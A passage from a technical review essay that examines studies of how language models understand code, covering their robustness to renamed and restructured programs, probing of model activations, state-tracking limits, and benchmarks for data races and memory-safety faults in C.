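Haroon's scoring may also exaggerate the damage because it relies on line numbers. Of the single edits, adding dead code and reordering functions did the most harm, and both move the faulty line. Renaming, which moves no lines, did the least. Unless the prompt numbers the lines, a model could recognise the fault but miscount its line. Counting is easier near the top of a file, which could also partly explain why models do better on faults in early lines.

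The study shows that these models are unreliable at naming a faulty line and that some harmless edits make them worse at it. I would not read the 78% as the share of their successes that depended on surface cues.

### Are names and comments fair evidence?

A comment doesn't change what a program does, but it is evidence of what the programmer meant. That evidence helps in finding faults, because a fault is a departure from what somebody meant. A reviewer who sees a comment that contradicts the code below it has good reason to suspect that one of them is wrong.

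That defence mostly doesn't apply to Haroon's edits. The prompt already describes the intended behaviour, and the paper's sample comment, "Summon ancient dragons", gives a reader no information about the program. The defence would apply to a comment such as "callers hold the lock" above handle(). A reviewer without the calling code can't check that comment, and most people would give it some weight.

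People also stumble over misleading names, as Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, show by comparing models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. These are the percentages of correct answers for the students and the two strongest models:

| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
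|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

The DeepSeek model did just as well with meaningless names but lost 12 points with misleading ones. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in code completion with models from 2024 or earlier. Confusing names lowered scores by 17% to 34%, while anonymous names never lowered a score by more than 6% and raised one slightly.

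The experts improved by 15 points when names were misleading, which Le and colleagues take as a sign that experienced programmers rely on structure instead of names. That may be right, but these "experts" are undergraduates who reported the most experience, and the gain looks more like noise in a small group. The model results are also weak evidence about current models, since none of the models tested has more than eight billion parameters.

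### Predicting what a program returns

Asking for a program's output removes the ambiguity about comments and names, because the author's intentions can't change the result. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska put nine models through this test. They used 479 contest programs from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 800 short functions from another, CRUXEval, and made five kinds of edit:

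- rename a variable to random letters
- mirror a comparison, so that n % 2 == 0 becomes 0 == n % 2
- swap the two branches of an if statement and negate its condition
- turn a "for" loop into a "while" loop
- unroll a loop, which means taking the last pass or two out of the loop and writing them separately after it

GPT-5.2 predicted 97% of the LiveCodeBench outputs correctly before any edit, 72% after the loop change and 29% after unrolling. Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 100% to 55% after the loop change and 30% after unrolling. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models depend heavily on "surface-level syntactic cues".

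However, the unrolling results are suspiciously similar across all nine models, weak and strong, which kept between 24% and 33% of their original scores. If the edit were confusing them, models that differ so much in ability would be unlikely to lose about the same proportion. More likely, only about three in ten programs contain a loop that the edit can handle, and the rest count as misses because the scores are percentages of all programs. Renaming works on almost any program, and eight of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, improved after it. Those gains may be inflated, because each program had up to two edited copies, which could give a model two chances.

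Gemini 3 was the exception in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's tests, falling from 77% on unedited CRUXEval functions to 68% after renaming. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) found that renaming variables barely lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the same benchmark, where it scored 99% on unedited functions. Unless the two teams used different variants of the model, something in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's set-up made Gemini 3 get many answers wrong even on unedited code.

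Spiess and colleagues restructured the functions, for example by swapping operands or adding dead code. Separately, they renamed variables to common names from unrelated projects. They also left the code alone and changed only the inputs:

| Correct outputs (%) | Unedited | Restructured | Renamed | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 96.6 |
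| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |

GPT-5.2 seems to be the clearest case of a strong model that depends on how code looks, although it lost almost as much accuracy when the code stayed the same and only the inputs changed. When the researchers reworded the prompt to mention data types and errors, it scored just 76% on the original functions and inputs. It wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, which explains only a small part of the drop.

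The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 had partly memorised a public benchmark and lost that advantage when the question changed in any way. If so, its real ability in this set-up is about 76%, and the drop is little evidence of how it would handle renamed variables in code it had never seen. Gemini 3 Pro lost between one and four points, and none of the eleven open models lost more than seven points to renaming. On short functions, the effect is much smaller in the better-controlled experiment than in the headline figures.

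GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 date from the end of 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. Programmers also increasingly run models as agents, which can search a project and use tools. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that such agents are still sensitive to how the surrounding code is structured. It also reports that running the same models inside a different agent can change how they rank on robustness, so a score for the model alone may not carry over to the product a programmer uses.

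### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Thimmaiah and colleagues ran the opposite test with a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. They wrote programs in a small C-like language and supplied formal rules for what each symbol does. In the altered version, they swapped the meanings of pairs of symbols, so that, for example, "+" subtracts, "-" adds, and "<" means "greater than". Suppose a is 7 and b is 3, and the program sets c to a + b only if a < b. The program skips that step under the usual rules, but sets c to 4 under the altered ones.

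A model might fail this test because formal rules are hard to follow, whatever symbols they use. To test this, the researchers also made a version that replaces the familiar symbols with letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script. Its rules are just as new to the model, but its symbols have no prior meaning that could interfere. The researchers also tested whether models could match rules to plain descriptions, and most did so almost perfectly.

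On 162 short programs adapted from human-written code, these were the percentages of correct final results with one of the two notations for the rules:

| | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

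For every model here except Gemini 2.5 Pro, swapped meanings lowered scores far more than unfamiliar symbols did. This is good evidence that the old meaning of "+" interferes with the new one. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's score under the usual rules from 26% to 78% but didn't help at all with swapped meanings. The notation used for the rules also mattered. QwQ-32B scored 71% on swapped meanings with one notation and 7% with the other.

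Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception to this weakness, at least on programs of about 20 lines. But on machine-generated programs of about 800 lines, it scored 69% with the usual meanings and only 26% or 39% with swapped ones, depending on the notation. Longer programs are harder even with the usual meanings, but the swap lowered its score much more on long programs than on short ones. The model may apply a new rule correctly for a few steps and then revert to the old one.

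Few programmers redefine "+", but many write methods whose names suggest something other than what they do. A method called close(), for example, might return a connection to a shared pool and leave it open. In an early experiment, replacing names with nonsense or misleading ones substantially lowered the performance of CodeBERT, a small model from 2020. *The Larger they are, the Harder they Fail* (Barone et al., 2023) reported that language models did not recognise swapped identifiers in Python, and that larger models did worse. That trend with size no longer holds in general, since the strongest model in PLSemanticsBench also handled swapped meanings best.

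### Valid or invalid?

Working out a program's final result takes many steps, so a model might understand the altered rules and still make a mistake. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a much simpler task, PrEx, in which a model only has to say whether a program is valid and, if it isn't, which rule it breaks.

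The study used 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and five invalid versions of each. The invalid versions divide by zero, take a remainder after division by zero, use an undeclared variable, or put a "break" or a "continue" outside any loop. All the models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters. On the short human-written programs, the best three scored 97% to 99% with the usual meanings and 71% to 81% with swapped meanings.

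Across all the models, swapped meanings lowered accuracy on those programs by a median of 19 points and unfamiliar symbols lowered it by 32, the reverse of the order in PLSemanticsBench. The design of PrEx can explain this difference. The swap exchanges multiplication and division but leaves the remainder sign, variable names, "break" and "continue" as they were. A model that ignored the altered rules would therefore miss division by zero but could still get the other five of the six kinds of program right, for a score of 83%. The best models scored slightly less than that, as we would expect if they barely used the new rules. Marinov and colleagues also found that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap.

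Unfamiliar symbols remove that shortcut, because the model has to look up which symbol means "break" before it can tell that one is out of place. Accuracy on misplaced "break" and "continue" statements fell the most in that version. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, still scored 98% with the rules in one notation and 88% in the other, so it could apply new rules when no familiar meaning conflicted with them.

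An answer that cites the wrong rule number counts as a failure, even if the model identifies the problem correctly. In one five-line program, the same DeepSeek model correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. Such errors are a minority. On the short programs, each of the three best models made 63 to 169 errors of this kind across all versions of the test, but called an invalid program valid 509 to 779 times.

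## Do models represent what a program does?

A model may miss a data race after someone renames a variable either because it failed to work out what the program does or because it worked this out but relied on the name anyway. We can't tell which from its answer alone, so researchers also look for representations of the program's state inside the model, study what models with this architecture can compute, and check the arguments models give for their answers.

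### Reading a program's state from activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In probing, researchers record the activations for many programs, along with a fact that the text doesn't state outright, such as whether the program holds a lock at a given point. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the fact from the activations, and test it on programs it hasn't seen. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in some form.

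Even when a probe succeeds, the activations might hold only a record of the text, from which the probe learned to work out the answer itself. The model might also never use the information the probe finds. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe's success doesn't show whether the model's remaining layers can read the answer from the same activations.

Jin and Rinard designed their experiment to rule out the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, works out what a program does. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer (the standard design for language models) on 500,000 programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Before each program, the model saw five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran, but never in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct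 program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

The researchers then probed the model as it wrote, looking for the direction the robot faced, its position relative to its start, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. As a control, they changed the meaning of the commands, so that "turn right" meant "turn left", for example, or "move". They traced the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new states from the old activations. If the activations held only the text, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones, because the text says as much about one set of meanings as about the other. They did worse:

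| Accuracy of the probe (%) | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Network with one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Network with two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

This is good evidence that the model tracked the robot's state. But the largest probe also scored 76% for meanings the model was never trained on, so much of its 82% could come from guessing common values or from the probe's own computation. The evidence for tracking is therefore the gap between the columns, which is modest. The training programs also had only six to ten steps, with no loops, branches or threads.

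*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) extends the method to models trained as coding agents. Linear probes found representations of programs in the models' activations, although the models weren't explicitly trained to form them. A linear probe can do little computation, so it is less likely to have worked out the information itself, but its success doesn't show that the agent uses that information.

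To show that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Jin and Rinard describe an experiment in which other researchers edited the board position inside a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The model's next moves then fitted the edited board. A comparable test for a model that reviews code would change its internal representation of a lock from held to free and see whether it then reported a race.

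### What a fixed number of layers can track

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all tokens at once. A longer input therefore gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) explains that this limits transformers to problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve for inputs of any length.

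Some kinds of state tracking probably lie outside that class. In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups in pairs. Finding the ball requires combining all the swaps in order. If TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for sequences of every length. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives an equivalent example in code, where the number of lines takes the place of the number of swaps.

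The theorem rules out a perfect solution for all lengths, but it doesn't explain a mistake in a forty-line class. A model could combine swaps 1 and 2 at the same time as swaps 3 and 4, then combine the results, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten such rounds and 64,000 take sixteen, so a model with dozens of layers has room, in principle, for far more swaps than any ordinary method contains. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that letting depth grow slightly with the input probably lifts the limit, while adding width instead would require an impractically wide model.

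Written-out reasoning relaxes the limit because the model reads each token it has written before it produces the next. If it writes "lock held" after one operation, it needs only that note and the next operation to continue. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that these written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve sequential problems that it probably couldn't solve without them. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the number of steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

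These notes take up space in the input, and many problems don't need them. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) attributes much of transformers' success to their ability to look back over the whole input, which often lets them search for an answer instead of tracking each change. For example, a model can check whether a program holds a lock by looking for the last operation on that lock.

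### Following a lock through a long method

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels of difficulty and introduces a benchmark, StateBench, to test them. Its examples use ordinary variables. The last column here applies the scheme to locks and objects:

| Update | Example | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | An object goes from live to released and never back |
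| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | A program takes and releases a lock repeatedly |
| Change based on the old value | x = x + 5 | Each call flips a flag from on to off or back |
| Swap | x and y trade values | Several pointers trade objects, one of them released |

Tracking state gets harder as more of the history matters. The state of a simple lock depends only on the last operation. The state of a flag that each call flips depends on whether the number of calls was odd or even, so missing any one call gives the wrong answer. Swaps are hardest when they involve five or more variables, because their order then matters in a way that simple counting can't capture.

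StateBench tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, called Sol and Luna. All four did well on write-once and overwritten variables. On the two harder levels, they fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. StateBench doesn't use locks, but its results suggest that current models can follow a single lock through a long stretch of straight-line code, and that they are more likely to lose track of which of several pointers refers to a released object after a long series of swaps. Such a series is rare within one method.

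Smaller models also depended on how the sequences were presented. Some with fewer than a billion parameters scored almost perfectly on write-once sequences in the style of an existing benchmark, but scored near chance when the same sequences appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells. This fits the claim that models rely on surface cues, although it provides little evidence about the large models.

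Real methods are also harder than StateBench because they branch. If a method takes a lock, returns early when a value is missing, and otherwise releases the lock, the last operation on the lock depends on the path. Ten independent "if" statements in a row create 1,024 paths. A reader can avoid listing them all by noting at each line whether the lock is held, free or possibly either. But that shortcut fails when conditions are linked. If a method takes the lock only when a flag is on, and later releases it only when the same flag is on, the code is correct, but a reader who has forgotten the flag will wrongly report a fault.

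### Dependencies within one function

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CoRe*, measured how well models trace such connections. Their benchmark covers three relations:

- **Data dependency.** One value is computed from another. In OrderFeed, the new value of the counter depends on the old one.
- **Control dependency.** One line decides whether another runs. The comparison with "PAID" decides whether order.ship() does.
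- **Information flow.** One variable influences another through any mixture of the two.

The 12,553 tasks come from 180 functions in C or C++, Java and Python, each at most 100 lines long. A model has to say whether a relation exists and, if so, give the chain of steps that connects the two ends. In a harder task, it has to list everything that influences a given variable or line. These are percentages on a smaller version with 1,584 tasks. The first column is an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of reports that are right:

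| | Relation exists? | Whole chain right | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 84 | 50 |
| o3 | 93 | 73 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 | 82 | 57 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 44 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69 | 28 | 3 |

The first column overstates how well the weaker models do, since a program that always answered "yes" would score about 64. The last column understates what models can do. A variable in the information-flow tasks has 17 sources on average, so a model that got each one right 95% of the time would produce a complete list only 42% of the time. The middle column is the fairest measure of whether a model followed the code, and the models' scores on it differ widely.

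Branches lowered accuracy more than length did. The share of chains that models got right was 24 to 45 points lower in functions with many conditions than in those with few, and 9 to 16 points lower in the longest functions than in the shortest. Longer functions tend to contain more conditions, so the two effects overlap. Early exits, such as a "return" in the middle of a function, lowered the share of complete lists by up to 22 points. Claude 3.7 scored almost 50 points lower on yes-or-no questions when a later line influenced an earlier one, as happens in loops, a mistake that reading only from top to bottom would also cause.

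*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRe as "approaching saturation", meaning that models score close to the maximum. That was already a fair description of the yes-or-no questions in 2025, and it also fits chains of control dependencies. Xie and colleagues had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 92% of those chains right, and when *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran them in two set-ups, the model got 100% and 97%. Both reruns used identical prompts, so a difference of a few points between models on this benchmark may mean little. The published scores for information flow are much further from the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer a current model, got 69% of the information-flow chains and 27% of the information-flow lists right.

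Even a high score on CoRe wouldn't settle the rule-gap claim, because the chosen functions call nothing outside the standard libraries, so every fact a model needs is in one function.

### Training on what programs do

Most code in training data shows only the text of programs. Meta's researchers argue in *CWM* (2025) that a model must learn "not just what code *looks like* but what it *does* when executed". They therefore also trained their 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on records of Python programs as they ran, including more than 120 million traced functions.

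A trace alternates between lines of code and the values of the local variables. In an example from *Debugging code world models* (2026), a program calls a function with x equal to 3, so the trace records that value. The next line adds one to x and stores the result as y, so the trace records y as 4 and marks x as unchanged. The model learns to predict each line that runs and the resulting values. It therefore learns to write down the program's state after each step, which, according to the theory, should help with long sequences.

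CWM predicts 94.3% of outputs correctly on CRUXEval, slightly below the best later models. The score alone doesn't show how much the traces helped, because CWM was also trained with extensive reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. Thimmaiah and colleagues note that such work assumes models learn a language's rules from seeing programs run, and they offer their test with altered rules as a way to check this assumption.

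For concurrency and lifecycle rules, what the traces contain matters more than the score. Meta's traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program. They would show a local variable changing, but not a database connection left open or another thread overwriting a global counter. A concrete trace also covers only one run, and a race condition may need an order of events that didn't occur in that run. Bayer and colleagues instead train on symbolic traces, which cover many inputs at once.

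### Right verdicts with wrong arguments

A model can also reach the right verdict through a wrong argument, and a benchmark that scores only verdicts will count that as a success. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) checked models' arguments about memory and resource bugs in C and C++.

In the paper's opening example, a function evicts an entry from a cache. It calls cache_remove(), which only deletes the entry's key from an index, although an outdated comment beside the call says that it removes the entry. The function then lowers a count of the entry's users, frees the entry if the count reaches zero, and finally logs the entry's name, which may by then be in freed memory. A model correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but its explanation attributed the free to cache_remove() and the illegal access to the line that lowers the count. A programmer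 who trusted this explanation would fix the wrong line. A second model, used to judge the explanation, also relied on the outdated comment.

Two security experts then read the explanations that four models gave for 64 pairs of real functions. One function in each pair contained a use-after-free and the other was its repaired version. All figures are percentages:

| | Correct verdicts | Faulty functions where the model named use-after-free | Repaired functions it called vulnerable |
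|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 16 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 13 | 38 |
| Sonnet 5 | 59 | 13 | 46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46 | 3 | 74 |

Guessing would get 50% of the verdicts right. The first and last columns imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the faulty functions but named the actual fault in 16%. It therefore identified the right kind of bug in fewer than a quarter of the faulty functions it flagged, and the same calculation gives a similar or lower share for the other three models.

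Hu and colleagues report that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their detailed results don't show how they reached that figure. The experts found unverifiable claims, for instance about functions the model couldn't see, in 19% to 34% of responses, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge, such as published bug reports, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge.

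In a larger test, the researchers had six models fill in a structured record instead of writing freely. The record listed the pointers, the operations on them, each state change and the verdict, much like the typestate diagram for memory. An automatic checker compared the entries with the code and with each other. It found wrong state changes in 39% of records with a correct verdict and 39% of those with an incorrect one. The verdict did not follow from the record's entries in 64% of the correct cases and 59% of the incorrect ones. The checker caught every error of these two kinds that the researchers planted to test it.

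Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. That is plausible, but equal error rates could have other causes. A model may reach its verdict in a way that the record doesn't reflect, in which case the errors measure how poorly it keeps the record. Or the verdicts may be little better than guesses, as they were in the experts' audit. Many of the correct ones would then be luck, and we shouldn't expect them to rest on better arguments than the incorrect ones.

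The repaired functions give clearer evidence about surface cues. All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, but there were only 37 real faults that all six missed. In about a third of the pairs, a model's record contained exactly the same kinds of error for the faulty function and its repaired version. This suggests that the models often respond to code that looks dangerous and miss the few lines that make it safe.

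Missing context made lifecycle errors worse. When checking whether a program failed to release a resource, the models flagged 75% of the faulty functions but also 73% of the safe ones, so their warnings barely distinguished the two. The models tended to report a leak even when the release could have happened in code outside the excerpt. Some records listed release operations that weren't in the code.

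### Is predicting text the same as understanding?

Some critics hold that a system trained to predict text can't understand what the text means. Jin and Rinard attribute to Bender and Koller (2020) the view that such a model only reproduces statistical patterns, however capable it looks. Bender and Koller allowed that programs paired with tests could convey meaning, but only to a learner that its developers had equipped to interpret tests. Jin and Rinard's model wasn't equipped this way and still learned to track the robot, which counts against the argument, at least in that small world. A defender can reply that grids from before and after each run are far more informative than ordinary source code. The dispute matters less in practice when models train on execution traces, because the text they predict then describes what programs do.

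Others hold that only success on new programs matters, just as we judge CodeQL by the faults it finds and its false alarms, not by whether it understands Java. On this view, a probe's accuracy doesn't matter, and the relevant evidence is performance on programs that a model can't have memorised. StateBench's generated sequences are a good test of that kind, and the results are mixed. Models do well on overwritten variables but fail on long series of swaps. The lower scores after harmless edits are also relevant, since an edited program is a new program. *CoRE* (2026), a different benchmark from Xie's despite the name, reports "superficial execution" in eight leading models and penalises answers that rely on shortcuts. Someone who cares only about results would object to a shortcut only if it failed on new programs.

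The audit matters on either view because a programmer who receives a bug report needs to know where the fault is and what causes it. A reviewer that reaches the right verdict but identifies the wrong line has failed at part of the job.

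## How well do models judge and write short concurrent and memory-managing programs?

CoRe doesn't cover threads or freed memory. Testing models on these topics requires complete programs with known answers, and competitions between verification tools have produced thousands.

### Five hundred C programs

For a study in May 2026, Bayer and colleagues took 500 tasks from SV-COMP 2025, a yearly competition for tools that either prove a program correct or show how it goes wrong. In each task, a model reads a C program and says whether it has one of five properties on every possible run:

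- **Memory safety.** The program never reads or writes outside the memory it owns, never releases memory wrongly and never loses track of memory it has allocated.
- **No overflow.** No calculation with signed integers gives a number too large or too small for its type.
- **Termination.** Every run ends.
- **Reachability.** No run calls a function that marks an error.
- **No data races.** Threads may make conflicting accesses at the same time only if all of them are atomic (indivisible).

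Each property has 100 tasks, and half of the programs violate it. The programs are 8 to 398 lines long, with a median of 56. The researchers removed all comments, since a comment might give the answer away. They ran 14 models four times each, with any optional reasoning mode switched off. These are the percentages of correct answers for a strong, a middling and a weak model:

| | Races caught | Race-free programs passed | Memory faults caught | Memory-safe programs passed |
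|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 74.0 | 94.0 | 73.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.0 | 97.0 | 27.5 | 97.0 |

Recall, the share of races a model catches, has to be read with the column beside it, because a model that gave every program the same answer would score 100 in one column and 0 in the other, for an average of 50. On data races, the average of the two columns is 98.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 84.0 for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 67.0 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which is only about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

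An unbalanced test would hide this weakness. In about 80% of the tasks in the competition's full collection, the program is correct. With that mix, Qwen3-Coder-30B would be right about races 85% of the time, even though it misses most of them.

Size doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion parameters, caught 81% of the races, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, caught 54.5%.

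Recall on the five properties also gives a rough test of the rule-gap claim. Averaged over all 14 models, recall was 79% for termination, 71% for data races, 67% for overflow, 65% for reachability and 62% for memory safety. If threads were a special weakness, models should have caught fewer data races than other faults, but they caught data races slightly more often than overflows. An overflow happens within a single expression, though the values in it may come from earlier lines. Memory safety, the property closest to lifecycle rules, had the lowest average recall and was also Claude Opus 4.7's weakest property.

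This comparison is only rough because nobody matched the tasks for difficulty. A race caused by a missing lock may be easy to see, while an overflow may depend on what a loop computes. Still, these results don't support the idea that models are generally worse at races when the whole program is short and in the prompt.

### Longer programs

On programs of 101 to 400 lines, the gap between strong and weak models became much wider. These are the percentages of races caught:

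| | All programs | 101 to 400 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 74.0 | 62.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.0 | 0 |

The scores for longer programs are multiples of 1/32, which implies that this group contains only eight racy programs, each run four times. Differences of a few points are therefore noise, but the weaker models' scores dropped too far for noise to explain. On memory safety, even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, did worse on longer programs, falling from 85.5% to 72.5%.

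The weaker models still approved almost all the race-free programs, so they were approving nearly every long program. We would expect this if they looked at only part of the code, as in the nearby-code claim, but also if they approved any program that was too much work to check. Longer programs also tend to have more threads and conditions. Adding irrelevant code to a short racy program would separate these explanations, but Bayer and colleagues didn't try this.

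*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer link between threads and errors, using all 2,328 termination tasks from the same competition. GPT-5 had F1 scores of 98% for programs that always end and 97% for programs that may not. Its few errors were concentrated in multi-threaded programs, and it made almost none on ordinary loops, arrays and recursion. The researchers present this as an association and leave the cause open.

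These results are compatible with the good scores on data races. A reader can find a race by looking for two accesses with no happens-before chain between them, without going through the interleavings. But deciding whether a multi-threaded program always ends may require working out what particular interleavings do. For example, one thread may wait for a flag that another thread sets only if it runs first.

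Sultan and colleagues also replaced function and variable names with anonymous ones, and performance didn't change, so the models weren't relying on names for this task. Every model's scores fell as programs got longer.

### How models miss a race

In one run of Bayer and colleagues' test, the 14 models missed 1,069 violations and raised only 148 false alarms, but in Hu and colleagues' audit, models wrongly flagged many repaired functions. The two studies used different models and different kinds of code. Bayer and colleagues used complete competition programs, while Hu and colleagues used functions cut from real projects, where a model can assume there are problems in the code it can't see.

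Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 read the explanation behind each miss and assign it to a category:

| | Data races | Memory safety |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the case that triggers the fault | 106 | 186 |
| Noticed the fault but dismissed it | 72 | 77 |
| Made an error in reasoning | 27 | 8 |
| Other | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 205 | 273 |

Devstral 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, dismissed a fault in a program that clears a 40-byte structure by writing 41 zero bytes. It calculated both sizes correctly and identified the last byte as outside the structure, but called the write acceptable because the extra byte would still land in the program's own stack memory and wouldn't cause a crash. That may be true on a given machine, but the prompt defined any such write as a violation.

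The 72 dismissed races don't fit the claim that models reason locally. To notice a race, a model must connect an access in one thread with an access in another. The models did this but then applied the wrong standard, often dismissing the race as harmless in practice. This is a poor argument because a C program with a data race has undefined behaviour.

The 106 overlooked cases fit the claim that models reason locally better, though only loosely. Models typically traced the expected run of the program and missed the inputs or timing that would break it. A model could read every line and still trace only one order of events. At most, then, about half of the missed races are evidence of local reasoning.

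The categories are based on the models' own explanations, which may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 misses only about two of the 50 races in a run, so most of the misses come from weaker models, and the table provides little evidence about how the best models fail.

### Training on every path at once

Symbolic execution runs a program without choosing specific values for its inputs. An ordinary run might set x to 7, but a symbolic run leaves x unspecified and records the conditions x must meet on each path. At a test such as `if (x > 0)`, it follows one path on which x is positive and another on which it isn't. If a path leads to a fault, the recorded conditions show exactly which inputs cause it.

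Bayer and colleagues ran Soteria, an open-source tool of this kind, on about a million C files from GitHub, which gave some 34,000 usable traces. They kept the 3,208 in which Soteria had proved that a fault occurs on every possible input. They then continued the training of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these traces for about ten minutes. These are its scores over all five properties, in per cent:

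| | Faults caught | Correct programs passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4 | 90.7 | 70.1 |
| Original model, reasoning on | 48.0 | 85.4 | 66.7 |
| After training | 56.7 | 80.0 | 68.4 |
| After training, reasoning on | 67.3 | 78.0 | 72.7 |

Recall rose by 17.9 points, but the average rose by less than three points. The trained model often ran out of space while reasoning and gave no verdict, which counts as an error. When it finished, it caught 77.1% of the faults and accepted 90.8% of the correct programs, a much larger improvement.

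One program shows what the model gained. It looks for the first zero in an array of N numbers:

```c
for (i = 0; A[i] != 0; i++) { if (i >= N) break; }
```

If the array has no zero, i eventually reaches N. The loop then reads A[N], just past the end of the array, before the check inside the loop can stop it. The original model labelled this program safe in all eight of its runs. The reason given in the printed explanation was that the array is on the stack, so accesses to it are valid. The trained model found the fault in all four of its runs. The check looks protective but runs too late, much like the useless safety checks that Li and colleagues describe.

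The improvement seems to come from the content of the traces. Recall fell to 40.2% when the researchers trained the model on the same C files without the traces, and to 39.9% when they used all the traces, including those without a fault.

A model trained only on faults might just become more likely to report them, and with reasoning off this partly happened. The trained model caught more races than before (65.5% instead of 57.5%) but passed far fewer race-free programs (57.5% instead of 83.0%), so it became worse at telling programs with races from those without. With reasoning on, it caught 69.0% of the races and passed 76.0% of the race-free programs. The gain in races caught over the original model isn't statistically significant on its own. Soteria doesn't check for data races, so any real gain in catching them would have to come from a general improvement in reasoning.

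Switching on reasoning did more for the larger Qwen3-32B than the traces did for the small model. Without extra training, it caught 74.5% of the races, up from 49.5%, and passed 99.0% of the race-free programs. The 14 models were tested with reasoning off, so their scores may understate what some of them can do in normal use.

### Results that no interleaving can produce

So far we have assumed that all threads see all writes in one order, which is called sequential consistency. Real processors often give a weaker guarantee so that they can run faster. Researchers study the difference with litmus tests, which *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025) describes as small programs for checking whether a particular final state is reachable. In this one, two threads each write to x and y:

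```
Thread 1:   x = 2;   y = 1;
Thread 2:   y = 3;   x = 4;
```

Under sequential consistency, the program can't end with x equal to 2 and y equal to 3. If x ends as 2, thread 1 wrote x after thread 2 did. Thread 2 had finished by then, and thread 1 still had to write y, so y must end as 1.

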